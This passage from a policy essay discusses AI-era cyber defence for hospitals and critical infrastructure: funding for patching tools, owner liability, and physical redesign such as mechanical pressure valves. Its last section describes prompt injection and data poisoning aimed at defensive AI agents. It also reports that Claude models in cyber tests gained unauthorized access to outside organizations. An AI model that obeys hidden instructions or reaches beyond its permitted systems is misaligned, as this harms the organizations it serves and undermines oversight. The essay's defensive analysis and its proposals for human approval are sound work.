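Most of these remedies will be slow to reach small hospitals. IAPS's *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* notes that federal agencies and critical infrastructure operators seemed less involved in the AI companies' early programs than technology firms. Some power, water and healthcare companies joined Glasswing in June, but many smaller companies in these sectors have nobody to run a model.

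Ee and Kraprayoon compare restricted access to a Covid lockdown, which buys time, but someone still has to make and distribute the vaccine. They want governments to choose which organizations need help first, pay for tools that suit them, and send engineers to install those tools. One US program, UPGRADE, is spending more than $40 million on automated tools for finding and patching flaws in hospitals. One of its teams is building simulated hospitals to test the tools, so that a bad patch doesn't interrupt treatment. $40 million is less than $7,000 for each of the country's roughly 6,000 hospitals. That may be enough to develop the tools, but installing and supervising them will cost much more.

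Buterin's harsher idea is to make the owners of hijacked equipment legally liable if an AI uses it to cause a catastrophe. This would give every company a reason to improve its security. It would work better on a bank than on a rural hospital, which might know what it needs to replace but be unable to pay for it.

Some equipment will stay vulnerable for years no matter how much anyone spends on software. The best protection for an old scanner is often to limit which computers can reach it. In *The cybersecurity treadmill has a speed limit. AI is blowing past it*, Steffenson goes further than limiting access. Idaho National Laboratory, where Steffenson works, advises operators to identify the functions that must not fail and redesign them so that no digital attack can cause the worst outcome. For example, a water company could fit a mechanical valve that releases dangerous pressure even if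 an attacker controls every computer in the plant.

Blank gives compartmentalization (dividing a network into separate sections) as an example of a one-time fix that stronger attackers will overcome. That is a fair worry when software enforces the divisions, since the software can have flaws too. It doesn't apply to the valve, which works the same way however good the attacker's model is. Steffenson gives no cost figures, but argues that redesign looks like better value as the cost of constant monitoring and patching rises. Redesign can't protect patients' records from theft, though, because staff need to reach those records by computer.

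### When the defender's AI is the target

A defensive AI agent needs access to the systems it protects, which makes it attractive to attackers. CSIS describes two kinds of attack that have already happened. In one, the attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read and gets it to reveal secrets or act against its owner's interests. In the other, the attacker corrupts the data a defensive system relies on, so the system gives wrong answers.

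Attackers commonly broke in through security products even before AI. Ee and Kraprayoon cite Mandiant's finding that the four most exploited flaws of 2024 were all in devices at the edge of networks, many of which exist to keep intruders out. An AI agent with permission to update all 5,000 computers at a hospital would be more valuable to an attacker than any of those devices, because whoever controlled the agent would control the computers.

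Agents can also do damage without an attacker. Aspen Digital notes that after the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic reviewed its own cyber tests and found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to outside organizations. The cases show that even an AI developer can fail to notice for months that its agents have left the systems they were supposed to stay in. Those models were being tested on attacks, so the cases don't show how often a defensive agent would do the same.

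CSIS says the best results for defensive AI still come from pilots and controlled settings, which is one reason to let the agent see everything but change very little until it is better trusted. But requiring a person to approve every action may be too slow, since the fastest PaperCut attack that GreyNoise described took over a school's network in seven minutes. A sensible compromise is to let the agent take steps that are easy to undo, such as disconnecting an office computer, and to require approval before it deletes files or installs software across the network. Hospitals would have to choose the permitted steps more carefully, because disconnecting the wrong machine could harm a patient.
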